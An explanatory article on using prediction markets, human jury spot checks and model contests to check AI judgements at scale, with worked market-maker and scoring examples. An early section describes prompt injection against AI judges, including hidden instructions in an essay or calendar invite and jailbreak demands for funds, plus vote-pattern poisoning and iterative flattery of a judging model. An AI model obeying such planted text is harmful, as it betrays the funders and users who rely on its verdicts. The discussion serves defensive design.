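# Checking AI outputs with prediction markets and human juries

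## Why use a market or a jury to check AI outputs?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on an answer that arrives later. The Cato Institute's *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson* explains that people on platforms such as Kalshi and Polymarket stake money by buying yes-no contracts, and the prices give a running probability of the event. The event is usually an election or an economic figure, but it can also be a small group's considered opinion of a piece of work. Several writers have proposed using such markets to check AI systems, which now produce far more judgements than people can read. Anyone could bet on what a trusted human jury would say about each output. The jury would rule on only a few outputs, and market prices would stand in for its opinion on the rest. The rival approach has people spend their time judging outputs instead of betting on them,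 with or without software to help.

Suppose an online forum uses an AI system to make 10,000 judgements a week about which posts break its rules, and its volunteers have time to check 300. (A foundation with 10,000 grant applications would have the same problem.) If the system errs 5% of the time, it makes 500 mistakes. A random check of 300 posts will find about 15 of them, which is enough to estimate the error rate to within two or three percentage points but leaves about 485 mistakes uncorrected. To fix those, the volunteers need either a way to identify which judgements are likely to be wrong or a less laborious substitute for their own judgement on the 9,700 posts they can't check.

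*Venire* (2024) presents a tool for Reddit moderators. It rejects panel review of every case as infeasible for teams that are already short of time. The tool's model learns from past moderation logs how each member of a team would respond to a case. Moderators can also flag cases by hand, and several moderators vote on each case that goes to the panel, with no betting involved.

### The trouble with a single AI checker

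The obvious cheaper alternative is an AI judge, a language model asked to rate each output. It can rate every output, and on ordinary posts it may well agree with the volunteers most of the time. But it is harder to rely on when people stand to gain from a wrong answer.

A language model takes in its operator's instructions and an applicant's essay as one stream of text, so the applicant can plant a sentence in the essay that the model treats as an instruction. In September 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, raised this objection to what he called "naive AI governance". He was responding to a demonstration in which a calendar invitation with hidden instructions got ChatGPT to leak its user's private email. He argued that if an AI hands out funding, people will put a jailbreak (text that gets a model to ignore its rules) and a demand for all the money in as many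 places as they can.

A checker that learns from user behaviour has a similar weakness, even without hidden text. Suppose the forum's system uses votes to predict what a moderator would do. An attacker opens fake accounts, finds comments that the moderator is sure to hide, and has the accounts vote on them in a fixed pattern. The system learns to associate this pattern with hidden comments. The attacker can then get any comment hidden by repeating the pattern on it.

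Flattery is the more common problem. An applicant with access to the judging model can revise a proposal repeatedly and keep the changes that raise its score. After enough rounds, the score mostly measures how well the applicant can please that model, even if everything in the proposal is true. Human juries also like polish, but an applicant can't test a thousand drafts on one overnight.

Whoever controls the model's updates can also change the verdict on all 10,000 posts at once, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether a change improves the model or favours someone. Moderation software gets its standards from the annotators who label comments for it. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes these annotators as a kind of jury in which the majority rules. A forum that installs such software therefore relies on a jury it did not choose and cannot question.

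Buterin had made a more general case in February 2025, in the essay *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*. It applies four tests, which he first set out in 2020, for a "credibly neutral" mechanism, roughly a set of rules that people can see does not favour anyone in particular:

- The rules do not name specific people or outcomes.
- The code is open, and anyone can verify that it ran as published.
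- The mechanism is simple.
- It does not change often.

According to Buterin, a language model fails all four tests. Training builds in preferences about particular people and outcomes. Even when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, nobody can tell from them what the model will do. The model is also among the most complex kinds of software, and its owner has to replace it every few months as AI improves. The tests are demanding enough that human jurors would also have trouble with the first two, but Buterin applies them to the rules rather than to the participants. He would keep the rules simple and let AI systems compete under them.

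His September 2025 post sketched how that might work, with an open market to which anyone can contribute a model, spot checks that anyone can trigger, and a human jury to evaluate them. On the forum, a hidden instruction might fool one model into passing a scam post. The owner of a model that was not fooled can bet the other way and is paid if the jury reviews the post. This gives people a financial reason to look for failures, which nobody has when a single model decides. The protection depends on how much the models differ, though. If most traders run the same two or three commercial systems, one well-written instruction may fool nearly all of them, leaving too little money on the other side to move the price.

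### The basic concepts

One of the 10,000 posts is an angry review that may or may not count as harassment. The forum opens a market in a contract that pays $1 if the jury finds that the post breaks the rules and nothing otherwise. A trader, who may be a person or a program, thinks this is 80% likely and will pay up to 80 cents. Traders who think it less likely will sell. The price at which they trade can be read as the probability that the jury finds a breach. *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson, 1990) gives the standard example of a coupon that pays $10 if it rains on Monday. If the coupon trades at $3.20, the traders' consensus is a 32% chance of rain.

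A market about one forum post may attract only one trader, who then has nobody to trade with. A market maker solves this by always offering to buy and sell. It is a funded program that sets its prices based on what it currently holds. Hanson points out that its funder gives money away only to people who move the price towards the final verdict, so the subsidy pays for information.

Resolution is the step that fixes the answer and so determines who gets paid. The person, vote or program that supplies the answer is the oracle. In Hanson's rain market, the oracle is a local meteorologist. On the forum, it is a jury of perhaps seven volunteers who read the review, the thread around it and the rules, and then vote. (Some designs use an AI judge instead.) A verdict on a small sample of posts is called a spot check. If five of the seven jurors find a breach, their verdict becomes the ground truth,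 the answer against which the forum scores every forecast. The ground truth can still be wrong. If the five misread a joke, the market still pays out on their verdict.

A forum can also work without trading, by collecting a probability from each forecaster and paying them by a formula, called a scoring rule, after the verdict. One common rule sets a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, counting a breach as 1 and no breach as 0. Someone who believes a breach is 70% likely and reports 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Exaggerating to 1.0 raises the expected penalty to 0.30. In general, a forecaster who believes *q* and reports *p* expects a penalty of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe.

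### Where the idea came from

The economist Hanson wanted researchers to bet on disputed scientific claims such as continental drift, with judges to settle each question years later. He saw that judges would cost more than a small market could pay, so he proposed an "audit lottery". For example, two people have staked a total of $10 on whether it will rain on Monday. The rules allow at most 10% of the pot for judging, but the meteorologist who judges charges $5. The $10 therefore goes into a lottery with roughly a one-in-five chance of paying $50. If the lottery pays out, the meteorologist gets $5 and the holder of the winning contract gets $45. If it doesn't, the contracts are worthless and nobody needs a ruling. The average cost of judging falls from $5 a question to $1, and traders still do best by predicting the verdict.

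Hanson later applied the idea to academic reputation. Overcoming Bias' *How To Fund Prestige Science* proposes giving every paper a small chance of careful evaluation by historians some 30 years later, while traders price the result conditional on the paper being selected. Overcoming Bias' *Intellectual Prestige Futures* suggests evaluating perhaps one individual in a hundred. Abramowicz (2021) proposes a similar legal scheme for compensating people who lose out from new legislation. A tribunal would hear about 1,000 claims instead of millions and divide the whole compensation fund among the intermediaries who had bought those claims, in proportion to its valuations. Buyers cannot know which claims the tribunal will hear, so they have a reason to price every claim carefully.

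*Applications of Security Deposits and Prediction Markets*, a blog post by Buterin (2015), extended the idea from science to online posts and credits Vlad Zamfir with much of the thinking. On an imaginary "PredictionReddit", upvotes and downvotes are bets. The author of a comment must place the first bet, that the comment is good, and the price determines how prominently it appears. Nothing else happens to 99% of comments, but the other 1% go to a panel, whose vote determines who gains and who loses.

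A year later, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano arrived at a very similar idea. Christiano (2016), in *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality*, proposed that a trusted moderator judge a limited number of comments and that a machine-learning model use those judgments and users' votes to predict the moderator's view of the rest. Within the week, Dai (2016), in *Combining Prediction Technologies to Help Moderate Discussions*, compared the two schemes and suggested merging them. The model would set the opening odds, people would bet against it where they saw a mistake, and moderators would read the comments with the most disagreement. Christiano replied that the model needed no special position, because algorithms can be traders too. A moderator could step in whenever a persistent disagreement had put enough money at stake to pay for the moderator's time. Other commenters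 doubted that a forum's users would accept such a system, and Christiano answered that most of them would notice the market's effects without ever seeing the market itself.

Buterin's *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs* (2018) developed the design further. The judge is a moderator called Doug, who has time for fewer than 0.01% of posts. People who bet on a post that Doug doesn't reach get their money back. Because a lone Doug could bet on his own rulings, Buterin preferred to replace him with a DAO, an organisation whose members govern it by voting on a blockchain. Gooen's *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems* (2018) listed important actions by AI systems among the things that people, and later AIs, might evaluate in this way.

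The name "distilled human judgement" comes from Vitalik Buterin's November 2024 essay, *From prediction markets to info finance*. In machine learning, to distil a large model is to train a small one to imitate it. Here, a trusted but expensive human process takes the place of the large model. Buterin credits Hanson with the idea of betting on what that process would decide, and imagines running the process 0.01% of the time, which on the forum means for one of the 10,000 posts. The new element was a supply of AI traders. Small markets tend to stay empty because a skilled person will not spend a day on research for a few hundred dollars of profit. AI traders work for much less, and in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024) reproduces, Buterin expects "reasonably high-quality info elicited even on markets with $10 of volume". The essay offers no trial to support this forecast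 about costs.

### Predicting the jury and trusting the jury

Arguments for these designs often conflate the claim that a market can predict what a jury would say with the claim that a jury can recognise a good output.

There is some old evidence on whether forecasters can predict a panel's decisions. Reason (2011) reports on FantasySCOTUS, a league for guessing US Supreme Court rulings. Its 5,000 members made more than 11,000 predictions covering all 81 cases of one term. The league got a majority of cases right, and its top-ranked experts got over 75%. Always guessing "reverse" would also get a majority right, since the Court reverses well over half the decisions it reviews. The experts' figure is more encouraging, but the justices have long public records, and a rotating panel of forum volunteers would give forecasters far less to study. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science*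 (2018) recounts that markets also did well at predicting which of 21 social-science studies would replicate. Those predictions were checked against new experiments rather than anybody's opinion, so the result bears only indirectly on juries.

Success on the first claim doesn't help with the second. Suppose market prices agree with the jury on 95% of posts, and the jury is right about 80% of them. The market is then right on between 75% and 85% of posts, and on 77% if its disagreements with the jury are unrelated to the jury's mistakes. Better traders and bigger subsidies push agreement towards 100%, which moves the market's accuracy towards the jury's 80%. A trader who sees that the jury will fall for a slick but empty grant proposal makes money by betting that it will. The market therefore fixes the flattery problem with a single AI judge only as well as the jury does.

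How well juries can check AI outputs is an open question. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* starts from the observation that people have limited knowledge and reasoning ability, as well as cognitive and ethical biases, and that the quality of their answers depends on how a question is worded. Hanson's 1990 scheme assumes that opinions converge when a knowledgeable and detached group studies a question for long enough. He thought this plausible for scientific claims but was less sure about the morality of abortion. Buterin meant his 2018 design only for unambiguous spam and scams, and wrote that on anything more subjective, a vote should poll what the community thinks rather than what it expects a moderator to think. By 2025 he was recommending a similar design for deciding who deserves funding, which is a much more subjective question than whether something is spam.

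*Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel* notes that an organiser with a fixed budget has to divide it between the two stages. The right split depends on which stage is weaker. In his prestige proposal, Hanson would investigate this before anyone builds the markets, by hiring several teams of historians to rank randomly chosen old research and seeing how much the rankings vary between teams. Teams that agree may still share a mistake, but if they disagreed widely, traders would have little to predict beyond which team happened to be chosen. The forum could run a similar test in an afternoon by giving two juries the same fifty posts and counting how often their verdicts differ.

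## How can a market predict a verdict that is usually never given?

If two juries agree on most of the same fifty posts, traders have something they can predict, and the forum can open its markets. Suppose it finds enough volunteers for a jury to rule on 500 of the week's 10,000 posts, or one in twenty. The week then goes like this:

1. The forum opens a market on each post, asking whether the jury would find that it breaks the rules, and funds a market maker to trade in it.
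2. People and AI systems read posts and trade wherever they think the price is wrong.
3. The forum closes the markets and records the last prices.
4. It draws 500 posts at random, and the jury rules on them.
5. On those 500, each share on the winning side pays $1.
6. On the other 9,500, traders get their money back, and the forum acts on the last price, for instance by hiding every post above 50 cents.

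The draw has to come after the close, or traders would study only the 500 posts that the jury was going to read.

The prices are also useful before the jury meets. In *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs*, Buterin uses a market partly because his moderator is slow and may be asleep when a scam appears. Readers' software could hide a post as soon as the bets turned against it, and the moderator would rule a day or two later, if at all.

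### The market maker's formula

If fifty people make forecasts, a scoring rule leaves the forum with fifty separate forecasts. A betting market merges them, but it needs more than one trader. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) combines the two in a market with one current forecast, which anyone may replace. Once the answer is known, each person who replaced a forecast receives the new forecast's score minus the old one's. In the logarithmic version, a forecast scores *b* ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct answer and *b* is a number the operator chooses. Moving this probability from *p*₀ to *p*₁ therefore earns *b* ln(*p*₁/*p*₀), which is negative if the move lowered it.

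Most traders would rather buy shares than submit probabilities. Chen and Pennock's *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) shows how to turn the scoring rule into a price list. If traders hold *y* yes shares and *n* no shares, the market maker calculates a cost function:

*C* = *b* ln(exp(*y*/*b*) + exp(*n*/*b*))

A trader pays the amount by which a purchase raises *C*. The price of a very small amount of yes is the slope of *C*:

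price of yes = exp(*y*/*b*) / (exp(*y*/*b*) + exp(*n*/*b*))

In the angry review example, with *b* set at $100, the price starts at 50 cents and *C* at 100 ln 2, or $69.3. A trader who puts the chance of a breach at 80% buys yes shares until the price reaches 80 cents. That takes 100 ln 4 = 138.6 shares and raises *C* to 100 ln 5, or $160.9, so the trader pays $91.6. If the jury finds a breach, the shares pay $138.6, for a profit of $47.0. If it doesn't, the trader loses the $91.6. By the trader's own estimate, the expected profit is 0.8 × 47.0 − 0.2 × 91.6 = $19.3.

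Stopping at 70 cents would bring an expected $16.7, and pushing on to 90 cents only $14.8, so it pays to move the price to exactly what one believes. (This assumes a trader who cares only about the average. Someone who dislikes risk will stop short of 80.)

The operator's loss depends only on the opening and closing prices, not on how many people trade. If one person moves the price from 50 to 60 cents and another moves it from 60 to 80, a finding of breach earns them $18.2 and $28.8, which again comes to $47.0. *LOPMM* (2026) gives the loss as *b* times the logarithm of the ratio of the correct answer's closing price to its opening price. For a yes-no question that opens at 50 cents, the loss is largest when the correct answer's price rises to $1, which costs *b* ln 2, or $69.3. With *n* possible answers and no shares sold at the start, the limit is *b* ln *n*, according to *Complexity of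 Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008), so a question with ten answers could cost $230.

A larger *b* lets people trade more before the price moves much, but it also raises the operator's worst-case loss. Chen and Pennock proved that, for the kind of market maker they studied, no formula fully avoids this tradeoff, because guaranteeing a minimum depth of trading keeps the worst-case loss from falling below a certain level.

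The operator can save money by opening at a better price. Hanson calculated that a sponsor who opens at honest odds expects to pay at most *b* times the entropy of those odds, a measure of how uncertain they are. For a post that looks 5% likely to be a breach, that limit is $19.9 instead of $69.3. For this reason, Dai suggested letting a machine set the opening odds. The largest possible loss increases, though, because a post that opens at 5 cents and turns out to be a breach can cost $300.

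Sensible opening odds also close a loophole. If every market opens at 50 cents, a spammer can post an obvious scam, bet that it breaks the rules, and collect up to $69.3 of the forum's money when the jury agrees. If the market opens at 98 cents, the spammer can collect at most $2. Buterin ruled out funding the markets in advance because of this loophole. In his 2018 scheme, people bet only against each other, so those who flag a scam earn nothing unless somebody has bet that the post is allowed. As a compromise, he suggested starting with bets at slightly worse than even odds and using the margin to fund a market maker once enough money had come in. Someone who later built a version of his scheme had each post's author fund the market on it. The AI company Gensyn runs markets on which AI model will win an evaluation. Its *LMSR Logarithmic Market Scoring Rule* describes a small trading fee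 that goes into a pool to compensate the market maker.

### What a 5% chance of a check is worth

The trader expects $19.3 only if the jury is certain to read the review. With a 5% chance of that and a refund otherwise, the expected return is 0.05 × 19.3, or about 96 cents. Studying the thread and the rules isn't worthwhile if it takes more than 96 cents' worth of time. This calculation also assumes that the trader will find a large error. If half the posts turn out to be priced correctly already, the average return to studying one is 48 cents.

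A forum is unlikely to spend $69 a post, but all these sums shrink in proportion to *b*. At *b* = $1, the subsidy is at most 69 cents on each post the jury reads, and the trader's expected profit is about one cent. That is too little for a person to read an angry review and its thread, but a program might do it if it costs less than that to run.

The simplest fix is to multiply *b* by twenty. At *b* = $2,000, a trader who moves the price from 50 to 80 cents has an expected profit of $385 if the jury reads the post. The jury reads only one post in twenty, so the overall expected profit is $19.3 again. The forum's maximum loss on a post rises to $1,386, but it pays on only one post in twenty, so its expected subsidy is still at most $69.3 a post, the same as if it had set *b* at $100 and judged every post.

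The trader has to tie up more money in the market, staking $1,833 instead of $91.6. Someone with only $91.6 could have moved the old price to 80 cents, but can move the new one only to 52 cents. If few traders have a lot of money to stake, the price will stay close to where it opened, however much they know.

The forum needs less capital if it keeps the accounts itself and draws exactly 500 posts. At most 500 markets can then pay out, so a shared reserve of 500 × $1,386 = $693,000 covers them all, the same total as 10,000 × $69.3. Markets on a blockchain can't easily share a reserve, and Buterin listed having to put up capital for each market as a drawback of automated market makers.

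At lower checking rates, the required stakes become absurdly large. If the jury reads one post in 10,000, the rate Vitalik Buterin imagined in 2024, the trader with *b* = $100 expects a profit of about a fifth of a cent. To restore the expected profit to $19.3, the trader would have to stake about $916,000 on one forum post.

Delay also reduces the return. At 5% annual interest, tying up $91.6 costs about 9 cents a week, so if refunds take eleven weeks, the lost interest cancels the 96 cents of expected profit. A larger *b* doesn't help, because the stake grows as fast as the expected profit. The forum has to draw its sample quickly or pay interest on deposits.

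### What happens to the posts nobody checks

Buterin's 2024 essay mentions two alternatives to refunds. The operator can pay everyone nothing, or treat the market's own price as the answer.

If the market pays nothing when the jury doesn't check a post, a yes share pays only if the jury reads the post and finds a breach. At a 5% checking rate and an 80% chance of a breach, a share that pays $1 is worth 4 cents, so nobody would pay 50 cents for it. The operator therefore has to multiply the payout by twenty, much as in Hanson's audit lottery. The table compares the options for a trader who moves the price from 50 to 80 cents.

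| Design | Stake | Result if the jury finds a breach | Result if the jury finds none | Result if the jury never reads it | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury reads every post, *b* = $100 | $91.6 | +$47.0 | −$91.6 | – | $19.3 |
| 5% checks, refund, *b* = $100 | $91.6 | +$47.0 | −$91.6 | 0 | $0.96 |
| 5% checks, refund, *b* = $2,000 | $1,833 | +$940 | −$1,833 | 0 | $19.3 |
| 5% checks, no refund, twentyfold payout, *b* = $100 | $91.6 | +$2,681 | −$91.6 | −$91.6 | $19.3 |

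The version without refunds gives the full incentive for a small stake, but the trader loses that stake 96 times in 100. A program that places small bets on thousands of posts can absorb these losses, but a volunteer who studies ten posts a week, gets them all right and usually gets no payout will probably quit.

The scheme is also riskier for the operator, whose loss on a single post can now exceed *b* ln 2. Someone who buys 1,000 yes shares pays about $931 and collects $20,000 if the jury reads the post and agrees. That money has to come from stakes that other traders lost on posts the jury never read, so the scheme needs many markets.

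Settling unchecked markets by their final price lets every market pay out without waiting for a jury, but it can reward traders for betting against the evidence. Suppose a jury checks 5% of posts, and the forum counts an unchecked post as a breach if its price ends above 50 cents. The review is trading at 30 cents. A trader who has read it carefully thinks there is an 80% chance that a jury would find a breach, but doesn't expect the other traders to look closely enough to push the price past 50. A yes share is then worth 0.05 × 0.8, or 4 cents, because in the other 95% of cases the low price settles the question as "no". The trader therefore expects to profit by selling at 30 cents, despite believing the post is probably a breach.

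The jury's opinion can change the value of a share by at most 5 cents, and the other 95 depend on the traders' guesses about each other. The price can therefore stay near zero even if every trader privately expects the jury to find a breach. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a way to settle a market by its last forecast, but it requires a random stopping time, flat pay for the last few forecasters and strong assumptions about what each trader knows.

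### Choosing which posts to check

A random draw wastes much of the jury's time because most of the 500 posts will be harmless jokes and obvious spam, and the volunteers would rather work on the hard ones. Buterin suggested making the chance of a check depend on how much money people had bet, and Dai would send moderators to the posts with the most disagreement. Both rules let traders influence which posts the jury reads. Traders care about this because bets on unchecked posts are refunded and earn nothing.

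Trading volume is easy to fake. Under Hanson's rule, someone who buys 100 shares and immediately sells them gets all their money back. A trader with a profitable position could repeat this until the post reached the top of the jury's list, at no cost. A trading fee would make this cost money, and counting only the money still at stake at the close would mostly stop it. But traders would still concentrate on posts they expect others to bet on, and a dull post with a serious error would attract nobody.

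Choosing by price can also reward traders for misreporting what they believe. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) gives the example of a project manager who will hire one of two developers and runs markets on whether each would finish on time. The markets put developer A at 60% and developer B at 80%. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If the expert only raises A's price to 70%, the manager hires B and the expert's bet on A is refunded. If the expert also pushes B's price below 70%, the manager hires A and the expert profits from having corrected A's price. The false bet on B is refunded because nobody will find out how B would have done.

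The same thing can happen on the forum. The jury has time for one more post and will read whichever is priced closer to 50 cents. An insult is trading at 70 cents and a joke at 60. A trader knows that the insult is 95% likely to be a breach and thinks the joke's price is right. If the trader only moves the insult to 95 cents, the jury reads the joke and the trader earns nothing. But if the trader also pushes the joke up to 97 cents, the jury reads the insult, and the trader's expected profit on it is about $20 at *b* = $100. The bet on the joke is refunded because the jury doesn't read it. The forum then hides the joke as a near-certain breach, although the trader who moved the price thought it was only 60% likely to be one.

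Refunds also distort prices when the choice of posts for the jury depends on something the price doesn't reflect. Because bets are refunded if the jury doesn't read the post, traders are betting only on what the jury would say if it did. Suppose 20% of posts of some type are breaches, and moderators who have seen complaints send the jury 10% of the breaches but only 2% of the innocent posts. Then 56% of the posts that reach the jury are breaches. Traders who understand this will price every post of that type at 56 cents, and a forum that hides everything priced above 50 cents will hide all of them, although 80% are innocent.

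Chen and colleagues proved that to remove the incentive to steer, the operator must give every option some chance of selection and divide each payout by that chance. If the jury reads post *a* with probability *d* and the ordinary score is *s*, the trader receives *s*/*d* when the jury reads the post and nothing otherwise. The expected payout is *d* × *s*/*d* = *s* whatever *d* is, so the trader gains nothing by changing *d*. This holds even if the forum uses the final prices to set the chances.

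To see why every post must have some chance of being read by the jury, suppose two traders disagree only about a post that the jury will certainly not read. Both expect the same pay from any given report, so no payment rule can make each of them strictly prefer to report what they believe.

The forum can therefore favour hard posts as long as every easy post still has some chance of a verdict. It could give 800 contested posts a 50% chance and the other 9,200 a 1% chance, which would take about 492 verdicts a week. It would then multiply payouts and losses by 2 on the contested posts and by 100 on the rest. Raising *b* twentyfold is the same remedy when every post has a 5% chance.

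Hundredfold payouts turn the $91.60 loss in the earlier example into $9,160. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) objects that small chances of a check make rewards erratic and expose the operator to large losses, and Chen and colleagues showed that the possible loss has no limit as the chance approaches zero. They also worked out the smallest chance that a budget allows, which is the largest ordinary payout divided by the budget. On a post that moved from 50 to 80 cents, the forum might owe an ordinary payout of $47. If it can afford $1,000 per verdict, the post needs at least a 4.7% chance of a check. If all 10,000 posts looked like this, the minimum would use up 470 of the 500 verdicts, leaving only 30 for the posts that most need a jury.

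Chen and colleagues doubted that anyone would use their remedy for real decisions, because a manager who has just learned that B is the better developer will not hire A because of a random draw. This worry is much smaller for spot checks, since a jury that is given a boring post loses only a few minutes. The forum can also publish the chances and the draw so that traders can see it kept its word. Their other practical concern also applies to spot checks. If the forum sets the chances only when the market closes, traders don't know how large their payouts will be when they buy, and they may have to deposit enough to cover the largest possible loss.

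Sealed forecasts might let the forum drop the random draw. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) shows that, under some technical conditions, a fixed selection rule can keep people honest if they all report at once without seeing each other's reports, because none of them can then tell which option the rule will pick. The forum would have to give up its running price, so it could no longer hide a scam before the jury meets.

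### Letting anyone force a check

Someone who spots a mistake shouldn't have to rely on a one-in-twenty chance that it will be checked. The 2025 proposal described in CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls 'AI governance' a "bad idea"* lets anyone trigger a spot check. If this were free, every user whose post the forum hid would ask for one, so challengers need to have something to lose.

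A forum could require a challenger to put down a deposit *D*, which the challenger loses if the jury upholds the forum's answer and gets back with a reward *R* if the jury overturns it. A challenge is then worthwhile if the chance that the answer is wrong exceeds *D*/(*D* + *R*). With a $30 deposit, enough to pay the jurors for their time, and a $10 reward, people will challenge only when they are at least 75% sure that the answer is wrong. A $30 reward lowers that threshold to 50%, but the forum has to find the extra money and jurors.

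Traders have another reason to challenge. The trader who moved the review to 80 cents expects 96 cents under the refund rule but $19.3 if the jury is certain to read it, and so would pay up to $18.3 for a check. With a flat $10 fee, the trader could spend up to $9.3 studying a post without expecting a loss, nearly ten times as much as before. But this trader has already corrected the price, so the jury would use its time confirming an answer that the forum was going to act on anyway, only so that the trader could be paid. If the forum rewards only challenges that overturn its answer, the trader may earn more by leaving the wrong price alone and challenging the answer after the market closes.

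Challenges also let traders exploit enlarged payouts. If *b* is $2,000 to make up for a 5% checking rate, a trader who can force a check turns an expected $19.3 into $385. The forum therefore has to pay traders at the ordinary rate on challenged posts and keep the twentyfold rate for posts it drew at random.

Other designs make the people who disagree pay for the jury, as Christiano had suggested. A reply to Buterin's 2018 post describes a doubling game. One player deposits a token and bets yes or no, and anyone can reverse the answer by depositing twice the previous amount. If nobody does, the side that made the last deposit wins the other side's money. A human judge steps in once a deposit passes 1,000 tokens, which happens at the eleventh deposit, of 1,024. The judge takes perhaps 100 tokens as a fee and divides the rest among the winners. Most disputes should end long before that, because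 people who expect to lose in front of the judge will stop doubling, as will people who are right but can't afford the next deposit.

The prototype in which authors fund the markets on their own posts combines this game with a market. When betting ends, the side with the higher price becomes the provisional answer. Anyone can challenge it by staking money, each further challenge requires twice the stake, and after a set number of rounds a moderator decides. Most posts are therefore still settled by price, but the guessing game described earlier matters less. A trader who thinks a review is really a breach, when its yes shares trade at 30 cents, can buy those shares and then force a ruling, provided the profit covers the stake and the risk of losing it. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for markets on which AI model is best at a task. Traders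 can submit test questions as evidence with their bets, a language model vets the evidence by default, and participants can stake money to dispute its ruling.

A challenge can only correct a mistake that somebody has noticed. One commenter on Dai's post objected that Christiano's scheme assumes many people are looking at a post. Challenged posts also aren't representative of the rest. If the jury overturns 60 of 100 challenged posts, that reveals almost nothing about the error rate among the other 9,900. The forum still has to reserve some of the jury's time each week for randomly chosen posts, to measure that rate and to give traders a reason to read posts that nobody disputes.

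## How can a few human verdicts rank many AI models?

The forum can also use its randomly chosen verdicts to compare AI systems without any betting. It publishes the week's 10,000 posts, and anyone with a moderation model can submit a file giving the probability that each post is a breach. After the deadline, the jury rules on 500 posts picked at random. The forum scores every file on those 500, for instance with the squared penalty described earlier, and uses the best file for the other 9,500.

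*Distilled Human Judgment*, a post by the leader of the Ethereum Foundation's work on AI and public goods, compares this to a teacher who grades only 100 of 1,000 assignments. Several models grade all 1,000 without knowing which ones the teacher graded, and the model that comes closest to the teacher's 100 grades sets the grades for the other 900.

### The log-ratio score

Deep Funding, a project that divides grants among the open-source software Ethereum relies on, has run several such contests. Few people could say what percentage of Ethereum's success is due to one software library, so jurors compare two projects at a time and say which contributes more and by what factor. Each entrant submits a weight for every project, and the weights add up to 1. The ratio of any two weights shows how much more the entrant thinks one project contributes than the other, so the organisers can check the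 entrant's weights against every comparison the jurors have made.

Suppose a juror says that project A deserves *c* times as much as project B, and a list gives them weights *a* and *b*. The penalty is:

(ln(*a*/*b*) − ln *c*)²

If the juror says A is worth 4 times as much as B and the list's weights give a ratio of 3, the penalty is (ln 3 − ln 4)², or about 0.083. A ratio of 5.33 gets the same penalty, because it is too high by the same factor. The penalty is 1.92 if the list weights A and B equally, and 7.69 if it reverses them and gives B four times the weight of A.

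Logarithms make the score the same whichever project is named first. "A deserves 4 times as much as B" and "B deserves a quarter as much as A" express the same opinion, but without logarithms, a list that gives A 3 times as much as B would have a squared error of 1 under the first wording and 0.007 under the second.

The penalty is also infinite if a list gives a project zero weight and a juror compares that project with one that has a positive weight. The 2026 contest used a more forgiving score, the sum of the absolute differences between a list's weights and those the organisers calculated from the verdicts. Omniacs.DAO reports in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* that it cut its error from 0.3626 to 0.3275 by leaving roughly the last 30 of 98 projects blank.

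### Blending the entries and dividing the prize

The organisers can often do better by blending the lists than by using the one with the lowest penalty, because different lists make different mistakes. If A deserves 8 times as much as B in one list and twice as much in another, and the juror says 4 times, then averaging the logarithms of 8 and 2 gives the logarithm of 4, which matches the juror. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, Gasquez describes trying several final adjustments to an entry in the 2025 contest, of which only this kind of averaging improved the final score.

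The organisers give each list a share of the blend, choosing the shares that minimise the total penalty on the jury's comparisons. No share can be negative, and the shares add up to 1, so they can also divide the prize. Under the rules in *Distilled Human Judgment*, an entry that makes up 30% of the blend earns 30% of a $30,000 pool. In Buterin's toy example, the best blend took 0.199 of one model's list and 0.801 of another's. Their owners would receive $5,970 and $24,030 from a pool of that size.

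With two lists, the first list's share is:

*x* = (*s*₂ − *r*) / (*s*₁ + *s*₂ − 2*r*)

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the lists' average squared errors, measured in logarithms, and *r* is the average product of their errors. *r* is positive if the lists tend to err in the same direction on the same comparisons. If *x* falls below 0 or above 1, the organisers use 0 or 1 respectively.

This formula pays people for correcting others' mistakes rather than for accuracy. Suppose the best list has an average squared error of 1. A rival with an error of 2 gets a third of the prize if its mistakes are unrelated to the leader's (*r* = 0). A rival with an error of only 1.1 gets nothing if it makes nearly the same mistakes (*r* = 1.02). The organisers lose nothing by ignoring the second rival, but someone who worked carefully and produced almost the same list as the leader may feel cheated. In the 2025 trial,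 according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, the organisers divided the grants by the winning model's list alone.

### Entering the same list twice

If an entrant submits one list under two names, the blend depends only on the sum of the two shares. The best sum equals the best share for a single copy, so the second copy earns nothing extra.

The formula can't divide that sum between the copies, because every split fits the verdicts equally well. This is harmless if one person owns both, but a thief who copies a rival's list could end up with the rival's money. Entrants therefore shouldn't see each other's work before the deadline. The opening post of *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* let entrants describe their methods after entries closed, so that nobody could copy those methods.

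Entering slightly altered copies of a list can earn a larger share than entering the list itself. Suppose the jury makes two comparisons and answers 4 both times. Maya's list says 8 and 4, and Tom's says 4 and 8, so the best blend gives each of them half. Maya doesn't know that her first answer is too high, but she replaces her list with two copies, changing the first answer to 7 in one and 9 in the other. The formula gives no share to the copy that says 9 and 60.5% to the copy that says 7. If she had entered only one of the two, chosen by coin toss, her expected share would have been about 51%. Entering both earns more because the organisers set the shares after seeing the verdicts, when they can tell which copy is more accurate.

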